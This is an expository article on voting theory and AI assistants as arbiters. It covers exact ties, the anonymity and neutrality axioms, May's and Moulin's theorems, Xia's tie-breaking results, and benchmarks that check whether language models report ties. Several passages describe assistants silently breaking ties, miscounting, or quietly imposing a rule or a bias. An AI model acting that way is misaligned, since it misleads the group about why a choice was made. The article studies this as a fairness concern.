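# Exact Ties and Indifference in Tests of AI Arbiters

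## Preference profiles, arbiters and ties

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' separate preferences into one decision. The simplest case is a vote between two options, where the option with more supporters wins. In an exact tie, both options have the same number of supporters, so this rule doesn't pick a winner. People can now bring such decisions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which are built on large language models. An assistant's reply to a tie is informative because, if it names a winner, the votes cannot be the reason.

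Suppose ten housemates have money for one purchase. Five want a dishwasher and five want a sofa. One of them types all ten preferences into a chat with an AI assistant and asks, "What should we do?" Nobody is undecided, all votes count equally, and the assistant hasn't been told how to decide.

Two companies built products for roughly this scene. Microsoft (2025) announced shared conversations for up to 32 people in which its Copilot assistant would help by "proposing options, tallying votes". OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) followed three weeks later and suggested, among other uses, "settling a friendly debate with an impartial referee". Nobody has been able to start a new ChatGPT group chat since July 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, and Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* gives August 18, 2026 as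 the start of its withdrawal of shared conversations. The case doesn't depend on either product, because a housemate can still paste ten votes into an ordinary chat.

### Ballots, margins and rules

The housemates are the voters, and the dishwasher and the sofa are the options. Each voter hands in a ballot, which can name the preferred option if there are only two and is often a ranking if there are more. The preference profile lists every voter's preferences among the options. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, gives an example with three voters and options a and b, where the first two voters rank a above b and the third ranks b above a. The housemates' profile is the same kind of table with ten rows.

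A profile in this sense records who cast which ballot. That detail is often unnecessary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* mostly uses a shorter form that records only how many voters cast each ballot. For the house, the short form is "five for the dishwasher, five for the sofa." The choice of form matters in a test because an assistant that receives ten separate messages has to count the votes itself.

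The margin is the number of voters who prefer one option to another, minus the number who prefer the reverse, which is also how Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, define it. For the house:

margin(dishwasher, sofa) = 5 − 5 = 0

A margin of exactly zero is a majority tie. If one sofa supporter changed sides, the margin would be 6 − 4 = 2, and with ten voters who all take a side, two is the smallest lead possible. (An indifferent voter, who judges the two options equally good, adds nothing to either side, so a 4–4 split with two indifferent housemates is a majority tie too.)

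Small groups can easily split evenly. Ten housemates choosing between two options can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 profiles, and 252 of them split five to five. If every housemate chose by flipping a coin, about one vote in four would be a tie. Real housemates don't choose at random, so the frequency of ties will differ from house to house, but an assistant that helps small groups is likely to encounter them.

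A voting rule takes any profile and returns the group's choice. Grossi lets the rule return a set of options. If the set contains two or more options, they are tied. Under simple majority with n voters, an option wins alone if at least (n + 1)/2 voters, rounded up, prefer it. With ten voters, an option needs six supporters to win alone. Neither purchase has six, so the rule correctly returns both.

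A resolute rule always produces exactly one winner. Simple majority between two options is resolute when an odd number of people vote and everyone takes a side, but not when the number is even. The housemates could fix this by adding a clause that the option earlier in the alphabet wins an even split, which would give them the dishwasher this time. The five who wanted a sofa could reasonably object that alphabetical order is irrelevant. They would be appealing to what theorists call neutrality, the requirement that renaming the options should rename the result in the same way and change nothing else. A clause giving the eldest housemate the casting vote would instead violate anonymity, the requirement that exchanging voters' ballots should leave the result unchanged.

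The house case has only two options, mostly so that the choice of voting rule can't excuse the assistant's pick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an election with 21 voters and four candidates in which A has the most first places, C beats every other candidate one-on-one, and B comes top if each candidate scores a point for every voter who ranks them above a rival. If an assistant picked any of those three, a tester could find a respectable rule to support it. With two options and one vote per person, the familiar ways of counting support all reduce to comparing the number of votes for each option, and in the house each option has five.

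### The assistant as arbiter

An arbiter is a person or system that turns a profile into one answer for the group. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, put AI systems into this role formally. They write the system as a function

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

where X is the input, each P is one person's stated preferences, and Y is the outcome. In the house, X is the question "What should we do?", P₁ to P₁₀ are the ten preferences, and Y is the reply.

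Bachmann and colleagues describe a social choice function as selecting one candidate. A chat assistant's output Y is text, so the assistant can still report a tie by writing "you are evenly split", even though the question seems to expect a single recommendation. If Y had to be a purchase, the assistant would be resolute by definition and could not report a tie.

There are five broad things it can do:

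- Report the tie. "Five of you want each, so the votes don't settle it."
- Break the tie by a declared method. "You are split five–five. If you're happy to leave it to the alphabet, that gives the dishwasher."
- Break it silently. "Get the dishwasher", perhaps with some sensible remarks about washing-up for ten, and no mention that half the house wanted something else.
- Miscount. "The sofa wins, six to four."
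- Decline to answer. "This is really a decision for your household", without the count.

Real replies will blur these categories. "It's a tie, but I'd go for the dishwasher" discloses the tie but gives no method for breaking it, so the choice is neither silent nor properly declared. A bare "Get the dishwasher" could conceal a miscount, and a tester would have to ask for the totals separately to find out. Declining and reporting can also look alike, since both leave the decision with the housemates, but after a report they know that the options are tied.

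The silent answer leaves the five sofa supporters unable to tell whether they lost a vote or the assistant simply preferred the dishwasher, and one extra sentence would have told them. This is a problem even though the assistant has arguably answered the question, since "What should we do?" asks for advice and the assistant may think a dishwasher is the better buy for ten people.

### Tests with known profiles

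A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In a benchmark with known profiles, the tester invents the housemates and writes their ballots, so nobody has to survey real people or argue about what they wanted. The tester therefore knows the correct count in advance and can check the model's reply against it.

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, built a benchmark of this kind. They generated 1,000 fictitious groups of two, four or eight people, gave each person a random rating for each of 5 to 50 items, and asked four small language models (7 to 14 billion parameters) to apply a stated rule, such as recommending the item with the highest total. They used ordinary code to compute the correct answers. The models' accuracy began to fall once a group had more than about 100 ratings, so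 miscounting was a problem for them at that size. Ten housemates with one vote each would produce only ten votes to count, far below that threshold.

Ties occurred often in that study, particularly under rules that use only an item's highest or lowest rating. Waterschoot and colleagues prompted the models to return a list of items in case of a tie, but they accepted any answer that overlapped with the correct list. If items 1 and 3 tied and a model named only item 3, they marked it correct, reasoning that a group gets one recommendation in practice. They call this a soft definition of accuracy and acknowledge that it ignores ties. The choice is defensible for their purpose, but the accuracy figures don't show whether a model reported the full tie or silently broke it.

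A tester can also settle ties in advance by fixing a tie-breaking order. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark in which the models are voters and not arbiters, includes tie-breaking orders in its checklist of materials that a complete release should contain, along with the generated profiles and the precomputed correct outputs. Fixing an order makes scoring easier because every profile has a single right answer, but the test then can't show whether a model would have noticed the tie.

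### Why an even split is revealing

Suppose an assistant favours whichever option is listed first by the equivalent of exactly one extra vote, and the dishwasher is listed first. If the household votes 7–3 for the dishwasher, the extra vote only widens its lead. If the household votes 6–4 for the sofa, the extra vote brings the dishwasher up to five, and the sofa still wins. The assistant therefore gives the right answer on all 772 possible profiles that have a winner, and it names the dishwasher on all 252 tied profiles.

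A tester who used only votes with a winner would give this assistant a perfect score and call it fair, because it always gives the same answer as an even-handed arbiter when one side leads. Close votes can reveal stronger biases. A bias worth three votes, for example, would also overturn every 6–4 result for the sofa. But only a tie can reveal a bias however small, because there is no lead for the bias to overcome.

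If the assistant answers "the dishwasher" to a tied vote, the tester knows only that something besides the votes produced the winner. It could be the order of the list, the wording, a view about kitchens, or chance, since language models usually pick their words with some randomness. To tell these apart, the tester has to run the test repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. The test also needs votes with a clear winner, because otherwise an assistant that called everything a tie would look flawless.

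### How much evidence there is

No published study seems to have given a language model an exactly tied vote among people and scored whether the reply reported the tie. Most of what researchers know comes from similar tasks, which differ from this test in important ways.

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, studies a closely related problem. Du gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options, chosen so that two standard rules disagreed. One option had the highest combined rating, and another had the highest minimum rating (the rating from whichever person liked it less). When the prompt did not mention who should choose between such rules, the models recommended a single option in 93.3%, 97.9% and 96.1% of cases respectively. When Du told them which rule to use, on 250 of the profiles, they found the right option in all 1,500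 trials. So a model can apply the rules correctly and still name one winner when the preferences alone don't determine one. When users asked to be consulted before any such trade-off, only one reply in 3,600 picked an option anyway.

That may tell us something about the housemates, but Du kept only profiles on which each rule had a unique winner, so none of these cases was a tie under either rule. When Du sent some identical prompts twice, the chosen option changed in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 20.4% for Claude and 10.0% for Qwen, so a single reply is weak evidence.

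The other closely related study is *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026). It paired questions that can be answered from a given set of preferences with similar questions that cannot, and put both to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B. Accuracy was much lower on the unanswerable questions, and close to zero in several settings. In one task, the models compared two bundles of items where neither bundle was better item by item. All four nearly always chose the bundle containing the single best item, even when the other bundle held twenty items. Few replies flagged this as an assumption, so the choice looks a lot like a silent tie-break.

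The bundle questions have no answer because a person's ranking of single items doesn't reveal how they would rank whole bundles. The housemates' ballots are complete and the count is definite, five each, which might make the tie easier to spot. However, Hosseini and colleagues found the smallest gap where a model only had to notice that an item was missing from a list, and the largest where nothing was missing and it had to work out that no answer followed. A five–five vote partly resembles both cases, because the equal totals are easy to see but the model still has to recognise that they don't settle "What should we do?"

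## Anonymity and neutrality, and why some votes have no fair single winner

When ten housemates split five–five between two options, provably no rule can pick a single winner from their ballots while satisfying both anonymity, which requires treating all voters alike, and neutrality, which requires treating all options alike. A casting vote violates anonymity, and choosing by alphabetical order violates neutrality. Social choice theorists call such requirements axioms. Both compare a rule's results on different sets of ballots, called profiles, so nobody can check either one from a single answer.

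### The two axioms

Write f for a rule and P for a profile. Grossi defines an anonymous rule as one that satisfies

f(πP) = f(P)

for every profile P and every permutation π of the voters, where πP is the profile after π has shuffled the ballots among them. Suppose the house has a chair, Ruth, whose ballot decides any even split. Ruth wants the sofa, Omar wants the dishwasher, and the other eight split four–four, so the house gets the sofa. Now let Ruth and Omar exchange ballots. The count is still five–five, but Ruth's ballot now favours the dishwasher and the house gets that instead. The result changed although the collection of ballots didn't, so the casting vote breaks anonymity.

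A neutral rule satisfies

f(ρP) = ρf(P)

for every profile P and every renaming ρ of the options. In words, if everyone's ballot has "sofa" where it had "dishwasher" and the other way round, the result must swap too. Under the alphabetical clause, a five–five split gives the dishwasher. After the swap the split is still five–five, so the alphabet gives the dishwasher again, when a neutral rule would have to give the sofa.

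Each of these tie-breakers violates only one of the axioms. Ruth's casting vote is neutral, because swapping the names on every ballot, including hers, also swaps the winner. The alphabetical clause is anonymous, because it ignores who cast which ballot. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2018) describes the same trade-off for committees, where using a ranking of the options fixed in advance violates neutrality and giving one member the deciding ballot violates anonymity. An assistant with a one-vote bias towards the first-listed option is like the alphabetical clause, since it treats the ten voters alike and violates neutrality only when they tie.

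Anonymity and neutrality are not hard to satisfy together. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, points out that a rule that returns every option, whatever the ballots, satisfies both. That rule is useless for making a choice, and the difficulty starts when a rule must also be resolute, meaning that it always returns a single winner.

### The proof with two voters

Suppose the house has only two voters, Ruth and Omar, and two options, A and B. Ruth prefers A and Omar prefers B. Suppose also that some anonymous, neutral and resolute rule selects A.

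1. Swap the names of the options on both ballots. Ruth's ballot now puts B first, and Omar's puts A first.
2. Neutrality requires the winner to swap as well, so the rule must now name B.
3. The new profile has one ballot for A and one for B, exactly as before, except that the two ballots have changed hands. Anonymity requires the winner to stay the same, so the rule must still name A.
4. A resolute rule can't name both A and B, so no such rule exists.

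If the rule had named B at the start, the same steps would work with the letters swapped. The argument also works for the ten housemates, with five voters on each side instead of one, and for any even number of voters choosing between two options.

Xia gives the proof in nearly this form and calls the result the ANR impossibility, after anonymity, neutrality and resolvability (another word for resoluteness). An ANR rule has all three properties.

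The proof applies to rules whose only input is the profile. An assistant may also know that the sofa costs twice as much, which is a good reason to buy the dishwasher, but it would then be choosing by price rather than by the vote. The proof also doesn't cover a coin toss, since the same profile can then have different winners on different days.

### May's theorem

Fairness rules out a single winner at five–five and, given one further assumption, makes a tie the only acceptable result. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, the mathematician Kenneth May (1952) showed that simple majority is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions, and simple majority returns a tie whenever the margin is zero.

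Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, a set of slides on the paper, sets out the notation. Call the options x and y. Each voter i has a number Dᵢ, which is 1 for preferring x, −1 for preferring y and 0 for indifference. The rule turns the list D₁, …, Dₙ into a group decision with the same three possible values, so a group decision of 0 is a tie. The conditions are:

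- Decisiveness: every list of ballots produces exactly one of the three values. Since 0 is one of them, a rule can be decisive in May's sense without being resolute.
- Anonymity: exchanging the voters' numbers leaves the decision unchanged.
- Neutrality: reversing the sign of every Dᵢ reverses the sign of the decision.
- Positive responsiveness: if the decision is a tie or favours x, and one voter then moves towards x while the others stay put, the decision must favour x.

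Anonymity means the decision depends only on the numbers of 1s, 0s and −1s. Suppose there are as many 1s as −1s. Reversing every sign leaves those numbers unchanged, so the decision must stay the same, but neutrality requires its sign to reverse too. Only zero stays the same when its sign is reversed, so equal support must produce a tie.

Now suppose x has more supporters than y. If x's surplus supporters become indifferent, the two sides are equal and the decision is 0, the tie that the conditions fixed first. If those voters then return to x one at a time, positive responsiveness makes x win at the first change and keep winning through the rest. By neutrality, y wins when y has more supporters. The rule is therefore simple majority.

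Without positive responsiveness, an arbiter could report far too many ties. Monotonicity, a weaker condition, requires only that extra support never remove an option from the winning set. Grossi shows that for two options and voters who all take a side, any anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule is a quota rule: an option wins alone if its support reaches some fixed number above half, and otherwise both options are returned as tied. With a quota of seven, the house would treat a 6–4 vote as a tie. With a quota of eleven, which ten people can't reach, even a unanimous vote would be a tie. An assistant that always answers "it's a tie" is therefore anonymous, neutral and monotonic, and of these conditions only positive responsiveness rules it out.

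Grossi gives a version of May's theorem in which simple majority is the only resolute, anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule for an odd number of voters who all take a side. An eleventh housemate who took a side would break the tie.

### Moulin's two conditions

With three or more options, an odd number of voters no longer guarantees that an anonymous and neutral rule can pick a single winner. Suppose three voters rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Renaming a as b, b as c, and c as a produces the same three ballots, cast by different voters. An anonymous and neutral rule must therefore pick a winner whose name stays the same, but the renaming changes every option's name, so no single winner is possible.

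Whether such a profile exists depends on the number of voters n and the number of options m. In 1983, the economist Hervé Moulin worked out how, in two results that are easy to confuse. Both assume that every voter ranks all the options without ties.

Xia reports that an ANR rule exists if and only if m cannot be written as a sum of divisors of n that are each greater than 1. The sum may repeat a divisor or consist of only one.

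**The common-factor condition.** Suppose the rule must also be efficient, meaning it never chooses an option that every voter ranks below the same other option. Then a suitable rule exists if and only if n and m! have no common factor greater than 1, written gcd(n, m!) = 1. Bubboloni and Gori state Moulin's theorem in this form.

Divisors matter because of rotations like the one above. Take six voters and five options. Five is 2 + 3, and both 2 and 3 divide 6. Start from the ranking a, b, c, d, e, and repeatedly apply a renaming that swaps a with b and cycles c, d and e. The ranking returns to its original order after six steps, which gives six different ballots, one for each voter. The renaming preserves this collection of ballots but moves every option, so no option can be the single winner. When m is not a sum of divisors of the number of voters, each greater than 1, every profile has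 at least one option that is unmoved by all the renamings that preserve its ballots, and an ANR rule can choose that option.

For small numbers of options the two conditions work out as follows.

| Options | An ANR rule exists if the number of voters is | An efficient ANR rule exists if the number of voters is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | odd | odd |
| 3 | not a multiple of 3 | not a multiple of 2 or 3 |
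| 4 | odd | not a multiple of 2 or 3 |
| 5 | not a multiple of 5 or 6 | not a multiple of 2, 3 or 5 |

The conditions agree for two options. They separate at three, and the smallest case that separates them is a strange one. Two voters rank three options:

- Ruth: a, b, c
- Omar: b, a, c

Swapping the names a and b turns Ruth's ballot into b, a, c and Omar's into a, b, c, so the two have exchanged ballots. If the winner were a, neutrality would make it b after the swap, but anonymity would keep it at a. The same contradiction rules out b. The swap leaves only c unchanged, so an ANR rule has to choose c, which both voters rank last.

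The house can end up in the same position if a freezer is added to the list. Suppose five housemates rank dishwasher, sofa, freezer and the other five rank sofa, dishwasher, freezer. The divisors of 10 greater than 1 are 2, 5 and 10, and no sum of them makes 3, so ANR rules exist for ten voters and three options. On this profile, every ANR rule selects the freezer, which all ten housemates rank last.

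The answer "the freezer" would satisfy both fairness axioms, but it would be wrong. Nobody would want that result, and a tester shouldn't accept it. The sensible reading is that the freezer has lost and the other two options are tied.

A recent paper gives the wrong condition here. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, attributes to Moulin the claim that an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists if and only if gcd(n, m!) = 1, with no mention of efficiency. For two voters and three options, gcd(2, 6) = 2, so on that version no ANR rule could exist. But it's easy to write one down:

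- If the two ballots are identical, choose their shared first choice.
- If exactly one option has the same place on both ballots, choose that option.
- If no option has the same place on both ballots, choose the one with the best average place. (There is always exactly one.)

This rule uses only the options' positions on the ballots, so it ignores who the voters are and what the options are called, and it always produces one winner. It is inefficient on 6 of the 36 possible profiles, those where the voters swap their top two options and agree on the last. This example is enough to show that the condition gcd(n, m!) = 1 should be used with the version that includes efficiency. Xia also supports keeping the conditions apart, as do Bubboloni and Gori. The error is in Feys's survey of earlier work and doesn't affect the theory's central object, a partition of the options into groups that the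 available information cannot separate.

The common-factor condition does hold without efficiency when the output is a full ranking. Bubboloni and Gori (2019), in *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, report that it determines when an anonymous and neutral rule can always return a single full ranking of the options. In Ruth and Omar's case, putting c first no longer helps, because the ranking must still place a above b or b above a, and swapping the names reverses that order. An assistant asked to rank the options therefore has fewer ways to be even-handed than one asked only for a winner.

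### Relaxing anonymity a little

Many groups don't want full anonymity or neutrality. Bubboloni and Gori consider a committee whose president properly has more say. They divide the voters into subcommittees and require members of the same subcommittee to count equally. They can divide the options into classes in the same way. An efficient and resolute rule that respects these divisions exists if and only if the greatest common divisor of the subcommittee sizes shares no factor greater than 1 with k!, where k is the size of the largest class of options.

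Suppose three people in the house hold the lease and seven are subtenants, and the rule may treat the two groups differently. Since gcd(3, 7) = 1, there is a rule that treats all leaseholders alike, all subtenants alike and both purchases alike, and always names one winner. It could follow the overall majority and, at five–five, go with the majority of the leaseholders, because three people can't split evenly. If there were four leaseholders and six subtenants, gcd(4, 6) = 2 and no such rule would exist. The leaseholders could split two–two and the subtenants three–three, and the original proof would apply.

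A chair is a subcommittee with one member. Because its size is 1, the condition holds for any number of voters and options, so a chair's casting vote is always available as a fix. The arithmetic is not a reason to give leaseholders or chairs more weight. The group has to have agreed to that first, and an assistant that introduced such a distinction on its own would be breaking anonymity without permission.

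### How common ties are

With two options and an even number n of voters who each toss a fair coin, the probability of an exact tie is

C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ ≈ √(2 / (πn)),

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the voters. This falls slowly. Making the group four times as large only halves the chance of a tie. The picture changes if the voters lean one way, as the right-hand column shows for voters who each prefer the dishwasher with probability 0.6.

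| Voters | Chance of a tie, fair coin | Chance of a tie, 60–40 lean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | about 3 in 100 billion |

A moderate lean hardly matters in a house of ten, where a fifth of the votes would still be tied. In a group of a thousand it all but eliminates ties, so an assistant that processes large consultations may almost never see an exact tie between two options. (These figures assume that people vote independently.)

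### How quickly the violations can vanish

A fixed tie-breaking order violates neutrality only when there is a tie, so violations become rarer as groups grow. In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, Xia (2020) worked out how rare they can become with three or more options, and found that the usual tie-breakers cause violations much more often than necessary.

Xia's method combines worst-case and average-case analysis. An imagined adversary chooses each voter's probabilities over the possible rankings from a permitted set, and the ballots are then drawn independently. Xia studies the highest probability, over all the adversary's choices, that the rule breaks anonymity or neutrality on the resulting profile. The main results cover the hard case, in which the permitted probabilities can average out to every ranking being equally likely.

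In that case, consider rules that award points by place on the ballot and break ties by a fixed order of options or by one fixed voter's ranking. For infinitely many group sizes n, the probability of a violation under any such rule is at least a constant times n^(−0.5), the same slow rate as coin-toss ties between two options. With Xia's alternative, the probability is at most a constant times n^(−m!/4), where m is the number of options. The exponent m!/4 is 1.5 with three options and 6 with four. If the group becomes four times as large, the bound for the fixed order halves, while Xia's falls to an eighth with three options and to 1/4,096 with four. No rule has a faster rate than Xia's when the number of options is even. With three options, the best possible exponent is 2, so Xia's rate could still be improved.

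The mechanism is simple enough to do by hand. Count how many voters submitted each complete ranking. Ignore any ranking whose count equals another ranking's count, take the most common of those that remain, and break the tie in the order it gives. Suppose the house votes on three purchases and the first choices are tied at five each for the dishwasher and the sofa:

- 4 voters: dishwasher, sofa, freezer
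- 3 voters: sofa, dishwasher, freezer
- 2 voters: sofa, freezer, dishwasher
- 1 voter: dishwasher, freezer, sofa

The four counts all differ, and the most common ranking, with four voters, puts the dishwasher first, so the dishwasher wins. Shuffling the ballots among the housemates doesn't change the winner, and renaming the purchases renames the winner, so anonymity and neutrality both hold.

The sofa supporters might still object that they lost because they disagreed among themselves about the freezer, while four of the five dishwasher supporters happened to agree. Anonymity and neutrality exclude reasons based on who voted or what an option is called, but they don't guarantee that the remaining reasons are good. An assistant that used this method would still need to explain it.

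The method also doesn't help the original house. With two options there are only two rankings, and in a tie they have equal counts, so the method drops both and a backup has to decide. Xia's theorem doesn't cover two options, but putting m = 2 into its formula gives n^(−0.5), the same rate at which coin-toss ties become rarer as n grows. The method can't improve on that rate because every tie between two options is of the kind in the two-voter proof.

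Xia's rates describe what happens as groups become large and include unknown constants, so they can't be used to calculate a probability for a group of ten. The later paper has a result that applies at any size. Xia calls a profile problematic for a rule if every way of breaking the rule's ties violates anonymity or neutrality on that profile. For any rule that is anonymous and neutral before tie-breaking, Xia shows that a single tie-breaking method can preserve both axioms on every profile that isn't problematic, so keeping fairness on one of these profiles doesn't require giving it up on another. When voters rank all the options, a computer can find the winner in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem.

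Much of this depends on voters ranking every candidate. In New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, voters could rank up to five candidates and leave the rest off. Xia shows that in such elections the ANR impossibility holds for every sufficiently large number of voters, so having an odd or prime number of voters does not avoid it.

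## Ties that no fair rule can break, and ties that depend on the rule

The housemates' first choices among three purchases were tied five–five, but their ballots also ranked the other options, and the winner depends on how a rule uses those rankings. Xia's method of following the most common ranking gave the dishwasher. The Borda count, a much older rule, gives the sofa. With three options, it awards two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last, so on these ten ballots the sofa gets 14 points, the dishwasher 13 and the freezer 3. Both methods treat all voters alike and all options alike, and both use only the ballots.

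The original vote was between only two purchases, so it contains no further information that could break the tie. But an assistant that names the sofa in the three-purchase vote may just have counted Borda points.

### Two ties among four voters

Suppose four voters rank three options like this:

- 2 voters: a, b, c
- 2 voters: b, a, c

Options a and b have two first places each, and two voters prefer each to the other. The Borda points are equal too:

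- a: 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6
- b: 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6
- c: 2 × 0 + 2 × 0 = 0

If a and b exchange names, the first two ballots become the last two and vice versa, so the collection of ballots stays the same. This is a symmetric tie, so by the proof in the previous section, no rule that is both anonymous and neutral can choose between a and b.

Now change the last two ballots:

- 2 voters: a, b, c
- 2 voters: b, c, a

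First places are still two each, and the majority comparison between a and b is still 2–2. The Borda points are not equal:

- a: 2 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 4
- b: 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6
- c: 2 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

Option b wins because a's supporters rank b second, while b's supporters rank a last. The tie is rule-dependent. The result doesn't depend on Borda's exact points. If a first place earns 1 point, a second place s points and a last place 0, then a gets 2 points and b gets 2 + 2s, so b wins whenever s is greater than 0.

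That makes b the sensible answer if the group hasn't agreed on a rule. But if it has agreed to count only first choices, the vote is tied, and a's supporters could fairly complain if an arbiter then brought in second choices.

Anonymity and neutrality don't require b to win. In Xia's proof that such profiles have a fair tie-break, one profile represents all those that differ from it only by shuffled ballots or renamed options, and the winner chosen for it determines the winners for the others. That winner can be any tied option that stays the same under every renaming that preserves the ballots, and a would qualify. An assistant that answers "a" on these ballots might therefore be following a rule that is fair in the technical sense, though the answer would be hard to defend.

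### A tie with no tied pair

The three ballots a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, used earlier to show that an odd number of voters doesn't always prevent a tie, form a Condorcet cycle. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Every margin is 1, so no two options are tied by majority. But all three options are in a symmetric tie, because renaming a to b, b to c and c to a gives back the same ballots. Each option has one first place, one second and one last, so Borda gives each of them 3 points. A tester who searched for ties by looking for margins of zero would miss this one.

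An arbiter that compares two options at a time could also miss the tie, because here the option it considers last always wins. If it starts with a and b, a wins 2–1 and then loses 2–1 to c. If it starts with b and c, the final winner is a, and if it starts with c and a, the final winner is b.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a worse version with four candidates and three voters, who rank them, from best to worst, B, D, C, A; A, B, D, C; and C, A, B, D. A moderator asks the voters to choose between A and B, then between A and C, then between C and D. A beats B, C beats A, and D beats C, each by two votes to one, so D wins even though all three voters prefer B to D. The encyclopedia presents this as deliberate manipulation. A language model that worked through a list in pairs could produce the same result by accident, even if it counted every vote correctly.

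Not every cycle is symmetric. Suppose nine voters vote like this:

- 4 voters: a, b, c
- 3 voters: b, c, a
- 2 voters: c, a, b

The majorities still form a cycle, but their sizes differ: 7–2 for b over c, 6–3 for a over b, and 5–4 for c over a. A rule can drop the narrowest majority, which leaves a ranked first, without using anyone's name. *The River Method* (2025), which proposes a rule for resolving cycles, reports that the rule is anonymous and neutral on profiles where no two margins are equal. When some margins are equal, the rule may need a tie-breaker.

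The same nine ballots give a and b 10 Borda points each, so here they tie under Borda. The 6–3 majority for a over b can break the tie.

### Finding the options that the ballots cannot separate

With more options, symmetry is hard to spot by eye. Feys, in a single-author preprint, describes a general procedure, which for votes comes down to four steps:

1. Count how many voters cast each ballot, ignoring who they are.
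2. List every way of renaming the options. Three options have six renamings, including the one that changes nothing.
3. Apply each renaming to all the ballots, and keep it if the counts come out the same.
4. Put two options in the same group if one of the remaining renamings turns the first into the second.

Feys calls the resulting groups the orbit partition. The three small examples come out as follows.

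| Ballots | Renamings kept, apart from the one that changes nothing | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × (a, b, c) and 2 × (b, a, c) | exchange a and b | {a, b}, {c} |
| 2 × (a, b, c) and 2 × (b, c, a) | none | {a}, {b}, {c} |
| a, b, c; b, c, a; c, a, b | both rotations | {a, b, c} |

Within a group, only information from outside the ballots can separate the options. That could be a coin toss, an agreed casting vote or a fact about the options themselves.

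This conclusion doesn't depend on the preprint. Xia uses the same symmetries to prove that a tie has an anonymous and neutral tie-break exactly when at least one of the tied options is in a group of its own. (Xia calls such an option a fixed-point decision.) In one of Xia's sample profiles, with ten voters and five options, options 1 to 4 never come last, so they would tie under a rule that elects the option with the fewest last places. Exchanging options 1 and 2 leaves the ballots unchanged, but options 3 and 4 are each in a group of their own, so a fair tie-break has to choose 3 or 4.

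Feys also proves that the orbit partition is the only grouping that meets two conditions, but this adds little because the paper defines both conditions in terms of the orbit partition. A more practical problem is that the groups separate options that differ in the ballots without showing which are better. In one of Feys's examples, there are eight voters, and two cast each of these ballots: a, b, c, d; b, a, c, d; a, b, d, c; and b, a, d, c. The groups are {a, b} and {c, d}. Feys counts eight ways to turn them into a full ranking and treats all eight as equally justified. Four of those rankings put c and d on top, although every voter prefers both a and b to both c and d. An arbiter should report that a and b are tied for first place and that c and d have lost.

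### When reasonable rules disagree

Sometimes several rules each produce a clear winner, but the winners differ. The introductory module *Complexities of Majority Voting* distinguishes this disagreement from a tie, which needs a further rule to break it.

Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, report the counts from that August's election. Mary Peltola had 75,799 first places, Sarah Palin 58,973 and Nick Begich 53,810. Alaska used ranked-choice voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to each voter's next choice. This eliminated Begich, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. Yet voters preferred Begich to Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451, and to Palin by 101,217 to 63,618.

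None of these comparisons is close to an exact tie, so an arbiter that called the election tied would be wrong. Peltola won under ranked choice, but Begich would have won under a rule that elects whoever beats every rival one-on-one. Alaskans had adopted ranked choice in a 2020 referendum, as *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) recounts, so the law had already settled which result counted. Housemates who type "What should we do?" usually haven't agreed on a rule, so choosing the rule decides the outcome. Du's experiment put language models in the position of making that choice.

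Such splits seem to be rare in American public elections. Graham-Squire and McCune knew of only one other documented case where ranked choice failed to elect the candidate who beat all the others head-to-head, the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont. But a tester can write such a split in a minute, even by mistake while trying to write a tie.

The same ballots can produce a tie under one voting rule and different winners under others. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, two voters rank A, D, B, C, two rank B, D, A, C and one ranks C, A, B, D. A and B tie on first places with two each. A beats every rival one-on-one, including B by 3–2. If each voter's top two choices get a point each, D wins with four. A benchmark that labelled this profile simply "tied" would mark down an assistant for answering A, even though there is a good argument for A. Symmetric ties,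 where no reading of the ballots favours one tied option over another, are the safe profiles for testing whether something other than the votes is determining the winner.

### A steakhouse and a vegan café

Real options have qualities, unlike options called a and b. If six friends split three-three between a steakhouse and a vegan café, the ballots are symmetric, but the restaurants differ in price, menu and opening hours. An arbiter may therefore have a good reason to prefer one restaurant, and that reason may have nothing to do with the count or with bias.

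Feys describes using such facts as broadening the input. If the input includes prices as well as ballots, exchanging the restaurants' names changes it, because the steakhouse would then have the café's prices. The two restaurants therefore no longer belong to the same group. A rule that breaks ties by choosing the cheaper restaurant still treats the options alike, since it would choose the steakhouse if the prices were reversed. So neutrality allows reasons based on what the options are. It is harder to settle whether the reason is the friends' or the arbiter's.

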